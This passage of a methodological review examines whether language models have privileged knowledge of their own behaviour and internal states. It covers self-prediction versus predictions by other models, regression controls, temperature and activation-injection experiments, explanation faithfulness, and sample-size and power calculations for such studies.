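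### What self-predictions add to other models' behaviour

Other models' average behaviour was the best forecast in the study, with a correlation of 0.53. The next question is whether a self-prediction adds anything to it. Let *y* be the target's measured rate, *m* the other models' average rate and *s* the self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar computed the *partial correlation* between *y* and *s*, which is the correlation that remains after removing from each whatever a straight line on *m* explains:

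(r_ys − r_ym · r_sm) / √[(1 − r_ym²)(1 − r_sm²)]

The partial correlation has the same sign as *b* in an encompassing regression with free weights. With r_ym = 0.53 and r_ys = 0.24, it is zero if the self-prediction correlates at 0.45 with the other models' behaviour, and 0.13 if they correlate at 0.25. The same raw score can therefore reflect no added information or a modest amount.

Direct self-reports based only on a description added nothing detectable, with an average partial correlation of 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.14). Self-predictions based on the exact items added 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this came from DiscrimEval (0.15) and Sycophancy (0.21). Of those two, only DiscrimEval was an outcome specified in advance.

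The effect is small and inconsistent. A partial correlation of 0.12 corresponds to about 1.4% of the variation that the other models leave unexplained. The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 cells, and 87 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the cells as independent, even though three evaluations use the same exam subjects, two use the same airline conversations, and three of the models appear twice.

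Blandfort and Pawar do not call the 0.12 self-knowledge, because it could come from any information that the self-prediction contains and the other models' average lacks. For example, a model might expect any assistant to give in on a question because it is confusingly worded. If the other models in the pool happened not to react that way, this general insight would count in the self-prediction's favour. Controlling for *m*, like controlling for any imperfect rival forecast, does not control for all public information. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales, which still predict drownings after controlling for people's impressions of the heat, but not after controlling for the recorded temperature.

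A regression that also includes the forecast about AI agents in general, *g*, would be a better test:

*y* = *a* + *k*·*m* + *h*·*g* + *b*·*s* + error

If the self-prediction only reflects a good reading of the items, *g* should take over much of its weight. The two forecasts differ enough for this to be informative, with a correlation across conditions of 0.43 in the main wording. Because there are four coefficients and as few as seven conditions in a cell, a researcher would need to estimate shared weights across many cells.

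Blandfort and Pawar's closest test used the six smaller models and the development data. They checked whether the difference between the two answers, *s* − *g*, predicted how far the target's behaviour departed from the other models' average, *y* − *m*. In two versions with descriptions and two with exact items, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 and every interval included zero, so asking about "you" did not seem to elicit anything specific to the target.

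This does not rule out private information, because the target produced both answers. A model asked about AI agents in general might work out what it would do itself and report that. Suppose that *s* and *g* each equal the same private signal plus independent noise, and that the signal and each noise term have variance 1. The signal cancels in *s* − *g*, so the correlation is zero, but each forecast still gets a regression weight of one third.

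Blandfort and Pawar found a hint of this in the development data, which they call an "answerer signature". When models saw the exact Capability items and predicted another model's results, their answers fitted their own results better (0.28) than those of the model they were asked about (0.21). The evidence is weak, because Capability was one of the two evaluations where the apparent self-advantage disappeared in the test data. Still, *g* should come from models other than the target, so that any private signal stays in *s*. A researcher should then run the same regression with another model's self-prediction as a placebo and compare the weights.

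### A rival that may not be available

The other models' average is an unusual forecast because it uses their measured behaviour in the same conditions for which the target's behaviour is being predicted. This is like predicting France's inflation for a quarter from its neighbours' inflation in that quarter. In the three exam-based evaluations, the models answered the same questions, so the average also reflects quirks of individual questions.

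This makes *m* a demanding control for testing whether a self-prediction contains anything private, but a less useful standard for practical forecasting. A developer who can test other models in a situation can usually test the target too, and self-predictions would be most valuable where nobody can test any model. Blandfort and Pawar say that self-prediction can be useful without beating this average. For a forecaster who has only the test items, the fair comparison is with predictions about AI agents in general, which did about as well as self-predictions.

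### No detectable gain in frontier models

To test whether more capable models know themselves better, Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on DiscrimEval, Capability, Sycophancy and reward hacking. They left out the evaluations in which a model acts as an agent over many steps, because some frontier models behaved almost identically in every condition. Direct self-reports from the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17.

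The interval includes zero, but it also includes an improvement of 0.15, which would be more than three times the average score of direct self-report. Evidence of equivalence would require an interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. Before the test, Blandfort and Pawar set that threshold at 0.05 and expected to show that any frontier advantage was smaller. The result did not meet this standard, so they report it as one of their three failures and call it a null result rather than evidence of equivalence.

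A second analysis is also inconclusive. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam scores gave somewhat better self-reports (r = 0.48, *p* ≈ 0.12). However, the frontier models' item-based predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. To the extent that the frontier models predicted better, this seems to reflect better knowledge of assistants in general.

### Training moves the target

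Binder and colleagues trained models on records of their own answers before testing them. Doing the same with behavioural rates creates what Blandfort and Pawar call a *fixed-point problem*. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 80% of a certain kind of question, and a researcher trains it to predict 80%. The training changes the weights that produce the model's answers as well as those that produce its predictions. If the trained model now says "yes" 65% of the time, its prediction of 80% describes its behaviour before training. Training it on the new rate may change its behaviour again. The process reaches a fixed point only when the trained model behaves as its training data describe.

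Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how often they answer "yes" to questions about their own behaviour and views. They then tested how well each model predicted its *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often it claims a trait when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". They chose this measure because it varies greatly between models. On 40 categories left out of training, the trained Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Scoring the predictions against the behaviour recorded for training would therefore have overstated the model's self-knowledge.

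Blandfort and Pawar argue that the problem grows with the size of the change in behaviour, but their four models do not show this clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed least, yet its predictions had the lowest correlation with its new behaviour (0.72). Llama-3.3-70B changed most, and they say that it partly describes its old behaviour. In their table, however, its predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

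Training can also make a model easier to predict, even without its self-reports. After training, Llama's self-reports on DiscrimEval improved by 0.22, but a forecast based only on other models' average behaviour improved by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 might reflect better self-knowledge, and the gains did not extend consistently to other evaluations.

Blandfort and Pawar also used Binder and colleagues' method of training a model to predict properties of its individual answers. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavioural rates hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a model can learn to read out a single answer because it computes that answer while processing the prompt, whereas no single computation contains its rate over many situations. If so, a model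 could have privileged information about its next answer but little about its behavioural rates.

Behaviour can shift even without training. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had models write descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to a fresh copy of the same model as its instructions. On 110 forced choices, agreement with the model's original behaviour fell from 0.979 to 0.918 on a 0-to-1 scale. Unrelated prose of the same nominal length also changed the models' choices, though slightly less on average. A researcher who leaves a self-description in the prompt while measuring behaviour is therefore measuring slightly different behaviour from what the model would show without it.

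## Experiments that fix the internal state or the forecaster

Blandfort and Pawar accounted for public information after the fact by controlling for what other models did. Researchers can also remove some of it in advance. They can choose the target model's internal state themselves, so that prior knowledge about the model doesn't help predict that state. They can also use the same forecaster throughout and vary only the information it receives.

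### Guessing one's own temperature

Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Each prompt named a subject, which was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft), and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1.

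They then took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three conditions:

- Self-reflection: the model judges its temperature straight after writing the sentence.
- Within-model prediction: the same model sees the sentence and a description of the prompt in a new conversation, and judges the temperature of whatever model wrote it.
- Across-model prediction: a different model does the same.

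Accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction.

If a developer always ran a model at temperature 1 and the training data mentioned this, the model could report its temperature correctly from memory. When the experimenter picks the temperature at random, nothing the model learned in training can be related to the choice, so a self-report from memory should get a weight of zero in an encompassing regression. Song and colleagues instead used every temperature with every prompt, which has the same effect here.

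Assigning the temperature at random only rules out knowledge from before the assignment. The temperature then affects the text, which anyone can read. An incoherent sentence suggests a high temperature to an outsider as much as to the model that wrote it, so the experiment still needs a cross-predictor that sees the same text.

Even so, the text might give the target more information than it gives an outsider. Temperature normally acts after the network has scored the possible tokens, so the sampled tokens are the network's only evidence of the setting. But the target can calculate how likely it was to choose each one. Suppose it would choose between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. These become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. If the less likely word appears, the odds that the temperature was 2 rather than 0.5 rise by a factor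 of 5.7. An outsider that considers both words equally likely gets no information about the temperature from either, because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature.

The models seem to have relied on style instead. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature. These fixed answers also limit what the experiment could detect, because they are right half the time. If a model identified its temperature correctly 62% of the time on the neutral prompts and gave fixed answers on the others, its overall accuracy would be only 54%. Including the type of prompt in the regression would help isolate that signal.

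Another difference is that the target wrote its judgment at the temperature being tested, so its final answer was partly random at high temperatures, while the predictors answered at temperature 0. But the target could read its own paragraph of reflection, which may reveal the temperature as clearly as the sentence does. A fairer comparison would show that paragraph to the predictors too and take every final answer at temperature 0.

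### Preferences drawn at random

An experimenter can also train a random state into a model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent's options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights. Common sense could not reveal the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

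Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models used from a fresh set of choices. These correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 when the original models, without the fine-tuning, answered the same questions. This comparison controls for common sense and shows that the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what people usually want.

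However, the original models had not seen the agents' choices. Someone who knew the random weights could predict the weights GPT-4o used with a correlation of 0.84, far better than the 0.54 for GPT-4o's own reports. An outsider who had to estimate the random weights from the 50 training choices would do somewhat worse, but could lose a lot of accuracy and still do better than the reports. Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider who may sample the model's choices can also estimate the weights it used. The reports are therefore privileged only relative to outsiders who have seen neither the training data nor the model's behaviour.

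A regression could provide a harder test, because the models did not learn the random weights exactly. Let *y* be the weight GPT-4o uses, *c* the random weight and *s* the reported one. If the reports correlate with the random weights at 0.64 (0.54/0.84), they add no information about *y* beyond *c*. If that correlation is only 0.50, the partial correlation between *s* and *y* is 0.26, and the reports contain some information about how the weights the model uses differ from the random ones. Common sense retained from the original model could explain those differences, so the regression should also include the original model's reports.

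Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the agents. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new agents whose preferences the experimenters had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This second improvement is harder to interpret because those preferences were not random, so the training may simply have made the models better at stating what most people want. Comparing each model's reports with the other model's weights would help test this.

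Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. They note that the training that instilled the preferences may also have instilled a tendency to report them accurately.

### A rival that sees only the input

Some researchers measure an internal state instead of setting it. They turn a model's activations into labels, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. The model could succeed by accessing its activations or by predicting the labels from the text. Singh and colleagues tested the second possibility by training simple classifiers on the input alone.

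One of the tests Singh and colleagues examined, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerns conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. For instance, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while its prompt gives the capital as Rome. The label records, on a three-level scale, how strongly an answer shows up in the model's activations. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the input embeddings of the words "France" and "Rome", which are fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up before any further computation. The table gives the share of correct labels.

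| | Llama 3-70B, true answer | Llama 3-70B, false answer | Gemma 3-27B, true answer | Gemma 3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier on input embeddings | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The classifier did at least as well as the models in every case, perhaps because the labels depend on how common the words are. But it trained on about 450 examples, while the models saw 30. In a fairer test by Ji-An and colleagues, both had between 100 and 400 examples, and the classifier again matched or beat the model.

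These results show that public information is enough to reach the models' accuracy, but the models' predictions might still add information to the classifier's. A researcher could test this by adding the model's prediction to the classifier's inputs and checking whether accuracy improves. Singh and colleagues did not need this test for their main conclusion, that the original studies had not established privileged access.

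Singh and colleagues also used a *random-relabelling* control. In one version of Ji-An and colleagues' test, researchers train a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence describes unethical behaviour, then label each sentence by whether the probe's score is high or low. A model can predict these labels by judging the sentence, without any access to its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still computes its score from the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle predict it, but the score no longer follows the meaning of the sentence. On the new probe's labels, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

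Meaning therefore seems to explain most of the original success. The control does not rule out access to other states, because a shuffled probe may measure a pattern that the model never uses. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might still reveal privileged access.

### States that leave no trace in the text

Text can't reveal a model's internal state if it is the same whatever the state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test in which a researcher adds the pattern for some concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model detects an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues repeated it with open models. The prompt is identical with and without an injection, and the model gives its verdict in its first token. An outsider can therefore do no better than give the same forecast on every trial, equal to the share of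 trials with an injection. Any reliable difference between the model's answers on the two kinds of trial is then privileged information, and the researcher doesn't need to train a cross-predictor.

Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3-27B reported an injection on none of the control trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt. Gemma seems to have responded to anything unusual rather than to injections in particular.

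In another version, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one of the two wordings, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| Actual trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The first two rows have the same prompt, but Llama reported an injection 40.2% of the time in one and 11.7% in the other, so its answers contained some information that an outsider could not have had. Singh and colleagues still count the result as a failure, because Llama described real injections as prompt manipulation almost as often as it described them correctly. That is fair if the question is whether Llama recognises an injection as such. The figures somewhat overstate Llama's performance, since Singh and colleagues selected the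 layer and strength of injection that gave the best results. An injection might also disrupt answers to any question, so asking an unrelated one under the same injection would provide a placebo.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* also holds the text constant, but it tests whether models can control their activations rather than report them. Four open models had to repeat a fixed sentence 50 times while trying to maximise a score, without knowing what it measured. Depending on the condition, the score rewarded activations that a probe classified as positive in sentiment, rewarded negative ones, or was random. For sentiment, the activations in the middle layer became more positive in all three conditions, so the rise alone was not evidence of control. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent across models and datasets. This is only indirect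 evidence about self-knowledge, because a model might detect a state that it cannot change.

### One predictor, two explanations

In most of the experiments so far, different forecasters made the self-prediction and the cross-prediction, so a difference in accuracy might reflect the forecasters' capacity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this problem by giving the same forecasters explanations from different sources.

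A target model first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor then has to say how the target will answer a similar question in which one or two details are different. It makes the prediction once with the explanation and once without it. In both cases it sees the target's original answer. The study covers 18 target models, 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. Its measure, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

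NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG is 9.55/27.5 = 34.7%.

The table compares the targets' own explanations with the replacements described earlier, which came from other model families and supported the same answer. It covers up to three of the strongest models in each family, with 95% intervals in brackets.

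| Target family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, other model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The advantage of a model's own explanations was small in every family. Other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain. The advantage in accuracy ranged from about half a percentage point for Gemma to 1.2 points for GPT-5. Much of the benefit of any explanation may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often expected the target to change its answer when the details changed.

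The design equalises capacity only if the same predictors read both explanations. According to the main text, the researchers excluded predictors from the families of both the target and the explainer. But the formulas in the appendix exclude only the explainer's family, so different predictors would read the two explanations. This could matter a great deal, because dropping Qwen3-32B (76.9% accurate with explanations) rather than Gemini 3 Flash (84.2%) from the five predictors raises the average accuracy by 1.8 points, which is more than the advantage for any family.

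### What else differs between the explanations

If the predictors are the same, something in the explanations must account for the difference. The targets' written reasoning cannot account for all of it. Most of the targets write out their reasoning before they answer, so an explanation might just summarise that text, and an outsider who could read it might explain the answer equally well. But the Gemma models do not reason in this way, and their own explanations still had an advantage. The advantage also remained with reasoning switched off in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.4 points) and GPT-5.2 (8.9 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 13.2).

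Style is harder to rule out. Some models' explanations may be easier for a predictor to use because they are longer, clearer or more like its own writing. Each family serves both as a target and as a source of replacements, so a family with generally clearer explanations should have a larger advantage as a target and reduce the other families' advantage when its explanations replace theirs. All five families had a positive advantage, so general clarity is unlikely to explain the result.

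Requiring both models to give the same answer prevents a replacement explanation from supporting an answer the target did not give. It also excludes questions on which no model from another family agreed with the target. The target's behaviour may be most distinctive on these questions, so the average could understate the value of its own explanations.

A more serious limitation is that the other model explained its own answer rather than the target's. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited several factors, including low pay and a junior position. When the researchers changed the description to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted the target's answer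 when they saw its own explanation, and got it wrong when they saw the other model's.

This shows that two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and that their explanations partly reflect those reasons. The paper concludes that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. But the replacement model was matched to the target on only one answer. Someone who had seen GPT-5.2 assess a few hundred employees might also have noticed how much weight it gives to time at the company. A stronger comparison would use an explanation of the target written by another model that had studied many of the target's answers.

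The comparison also tests for equal accuracy. An encompassing version would give the predictors the rival's explanation first and then add the target's own. As a placebo, the researcher would add a second rival's explanation in place of the target's.

### Models trained to explain each other

Li and colleagues gave outsiders far more to learn from. Besides training models to describe features, as discussed earlier, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on themselves and on each other. They kept the target fixed and trained only the explainer, so the target's behaviour did not shift as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments.

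In the first experiment, the target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the sentence and the replacement activations, and had to say whether the answer would change and what it would be. In the second, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what the target would have answered without the hint. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

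| Target | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Both models explained themselves better than the other model explained them. Averaging the two gaps, as for Binder and colleagues' models, gives an interaction of 8.4 points for the replaced activations and 16.2 for the removed hint. The second figure comes mostly from Qwen, whose gap was 25.3 points, compared with 7.1 for Llama. The hints were also worded differently for the two targets, so an explainer may not have been equally strong on both.

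Singh and colleagues argue that such advantages follow from the models' architecture, because only an outsider has to translate the target's activations. This fits the results for feature descriptions, but it cannot explain the results for hints, where the explainers received only text. It also explains little of the result for replaced activations. When Li and colleagues removed the activations from the explainer's input, Qwen's accuracy at explaining itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%. Even without the activations, both did better than the outsider that received them. The advantage probably comes mainly from a model's ability to work out how it would answer, as in self-simulation.

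It is less clear how much an outsider could learn with more training. Li and colleagues varied the number of training examples in the feature-description experiment. When both models were trained on 0.8% of the available features, Llama-3.1-8B scored more than 25 points higher than Qwen3-8B at describing Llama's features. With the full training set, the gap was 6 points. Most of the early advantage therefore came from Llama learning faster, not from a limit on what an outsider could learn.

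A related model can explain a target better than the target explains itself. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, it scored 43 out of 100 at describing its own features. On the same features, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34 and the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B scored 57. The instruction-trained version's activations may have differed slightly from the target's, but its greater skill at following instructions outweighed any difference.

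## How many test items a convincing study needs

Reported advantages for self-prediction range from 25 percentage points, for Qwen3-8B predicting its answers without a hint, to 0.8 points, for GPT-3.5. Detecting the first would take a few dozen test items, and detecting the second would take tens of thousands. Anyone planning a new study therefore has to decide how small an advantage it should be able to detect.

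*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the sample sizes below assume these values unless stated otherwise.

### Right-or-wrong predictions

Suppose a target model and a cross-predictor both predict "even" or "odd" for each item. Let *g* be the gap in their accuracy and *q* the share of items on which exactly one is right. The loss differential then has mean *g* and variance *q* − *g*², as it did for Binder and colleagues' models. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use the same variance to compare language models with compressed copies of themselves, and trace the method to Miettinen (1968).

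With *n* independent items, the standard error of the gap is √((*q* − *g*²)/*n*). The test rejects when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. Raising the success rate to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all, and 2.80² is about 7.85. This gives

*n* = 7.85(*q* − *g*²)/*g*²

| Accuracy gap | Items needed, *q* = 0.2 | Items needed, *q* = 0.4 |
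|---|---|---|
| 16.7 points | 48 | 105 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,250 |
| 2 points | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 0.8 points | 24,500 | 49,100 |

The 16.7-point gap is Llama's advantage in Binder and colleagues' experiments. With *q* = 0.2 and 3,500 items, roughly the size of Xiao and colleagues' test set, the smallest gap a study can detect with 80% power is about 2.1 points.

The researcher has to guess *q* before collecting the data. If two predictors are each right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated, *q* is 2*p*(1 − *p*). But real models tend to fail on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), half the value for unrelated errors. That suggests a *q* of about 0.25 for predictors that are right half the time and 0.17 for predictors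 that are right 78% of the time.

A lower guess for *q* comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh who co-authored *Can LLMs Introspect?*). In 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it, the median *q* was 0.12, and on MMLU it was 0.14. Two separately trained predictors would normally disagree more than that.

Both sets of figures concern correct answers to benchmark questions, so a pilot study of self-prediction would be a better guide. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that pilot data can work very well for this purpose. On one reading-comprehension test, agreement rates between pairs of models on the development questions correlated at 0.99 with their agreement rates on the test questions. Zhuang and colleagues recommend publishing the number of items that only the first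 model got right and the number that only the second got right, so that readers can check the assumed *q*.

### Small studies and their error bars

If a study is too small, a significant result can also overstate the gap. Suppose the true gap is 2 points, *q* is 0.2 and the study has 500 items. The standard error is then also 2 points, so the result is significant only about 17% of the time. A significant result in favour of self-prediction requires an observed gap of at least 3.9 points, which is about twice the true gap.

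Card and colleagues showed that studies with too few test items were common in language research. One standard test set had 1,725 items, enough to detect improvements of about 1.6 points, but the improvements researchers claimed on it averaged 0.6 points. Small test sets are still a problem in safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found that eight sets of harmful prompts had between 15% and 59% power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate.

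The normal approximation behind the formula is also inaccurate in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. If two predictors never disagreed in a pilot of 20 items, the usual standard error of the gap would be zero, which wrongly implies certainty.

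For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. For two models tested on the same items, they recommend a Bayesian method that allows for correlated results. An exact test is another option for right-or-wrong predictions. It uses only the items that exactly one predictor gets right and calculates how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. The 105-item study in the table would have about 42 such items, split roughly 30 to 12. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time.

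Researchers can also get more information from each item by scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, rather than marking a single answer right or wrong, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In his main example, the scores have a paired variance of 1/9, and 969 questions are enough to detect a gap of 3 points. Right-or-wrong predictions with *q* = 0.2 would need about 1,740 questions to detect the same gap.

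If the target answers at temperature 1, its answers to the same prompt vary, and averaging several of them removes some of this noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the variation between items. If the target's probability of answering "even" is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across items, its variance is 1/12, but at temperature 0 every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4.

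### Sizing the encompassing test

For an encompassing test, the natural measure of effect size is the partial correlation *r* between the outcome and the self-prediction after accounting for the cross-prediction. A standard transformation, atanh(*r*), makes its sampling distribution approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 4). The number of items is then

*n* = 7.85/atanh(*r*)² + 4

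which gives about 195 items for *r* = 0.2, 784 for *r* = 0.1 and 3,139 for *r* = 0.05. Blandfort and Pawar's average of 0.12, for self-predictions based on the exact test items, suggests planning for about 0.1 or less.

Which test needs fewer items depends on how the two forecasts overlap. In the first two rows of the next table, half the answers are even and each predictor makes the same number of errors in both directions.

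| | Accuracy of self-prediction | Accuracy of cross-prediction | *q* | Items for equal-accuracy test | *r* | Items for encompassing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, different errors | 70% | 70% | 0.3 | No number is enough | 0.29 | 95 |
| Self-prediction more accurate | 75% | 70% | 0.2 | 620 | 0.35 | 61 |
| Outsider says "even" too often | 65% | 63% | 0.2 | 3,920 | 0 | No number is enough |

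In the first row, the two models are equally accurate, so the equal-accuracy test has no difference to detect. The encompassing test can still detect an effect because an answer is more likely to be even when both models predict "even" than when only one does. In the second row, for the same reason, the encompassing test needs only about a tenth as many items as the equal-accuracy test.

In the third row, the cross-predictor predicts "even" on 60% of items, but the answer is even on only 45% of those. The self-prediction is the same except that a random third of these predictions are switched to "odd". Each switch is right 55% of the time, so the self-prediction is two points more accurate. Because the switches are random, it adds no information about *which* answers are odd, and the regression gives it no weight. The equal-accuracy test is more powerful here only because it detects a bias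 in the cross-predictor, which isn't evidence of privileged information.

The formula for *r* is only approximate when the outcome is yes or no. Card and colleagues recommend simulation when a formula fits poorly. The researcher generates thousands of artificial datasets with the assumed effect, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it gives a significant result in the right direction. The artificial data can also include several items from each task, a feature the formulas so far do not account for.

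### Fifty items from one task

Test items that share a task, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments, are usually not independent. Suppose that each task has *m* items and that the quantities being averaged have a correlation of ρ within a task. The number of items required then grows by a factor known as the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 items per task and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the requirement rises from 784 items to about 2,705, spread over about 54 tasks. With ten items per task, the factor is 1.45, and the study needs about 1,140 items from 114 tasks. Using fewer items per task reduces the total number of items but requires writing more tasks.

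Adding items to the same tasks soon stops helping, because *T* tasks never provide more information than *T*/ρ independent items, however many items they contain. With ρ = 0.05, the six test tasks of Binder and colleagues are equivalent to at most 120 independent items, which is just enough to detect a gap of 16.7 points with *q* = 0.4. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 at the same ρ would take at least 40 tasks.

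The correlation within a group, ρ, varies greatly between kinds of data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. At 50 items per group, these values give design effects of 37 and 2.8. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when Qiu drew ten problems from each of ten templates. These figures are for one model's score, and ρ may be lower for a gap between two predictors because some of the variation in difficulty cancels.

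The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would.

Clustered standard errors need many groups. Qiu tested a similar method that resamples whole groups and builds 95% intervals from the results. The intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two code repositories, and never with one repository. Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow in small samples. A study with six tasks therefore can't reliably estimate from its own data how much its result would change with new tasks.

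Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 groups. Published item-by-item predictions from earlier self-prediction studies could provide this estimate, although ρ may differ between models. Qiu also warns that groups can be larger than they look. For example, the maths templates came in easier and harder versions of the same original questions, so pilot and test data that shared no templates could still share questions.

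### Wordings, training runs and models

The right sample size depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A study can only generalise over things that it varies.

| What the study varies | What a significant result can support |
|---|---|
| Items | These trained predictors would differ on new items from the same tasks |
| Tasks | They would also differ on new tasks of a similar kind |
| Prompt wordings | The difference does not depend on how the question is phrased |
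| Training runs | The training method, rather than one lucky run, produces the difference |
| Target models | The finding applies to other models of the kind tested |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explicitly treats items and prompt wordings as random samples, because researchers want conclusions that extend to items and wordings they did not try. It treats the language models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately. A self-prediction study that does the same can support conclusions about the models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama, but not about language models in general.

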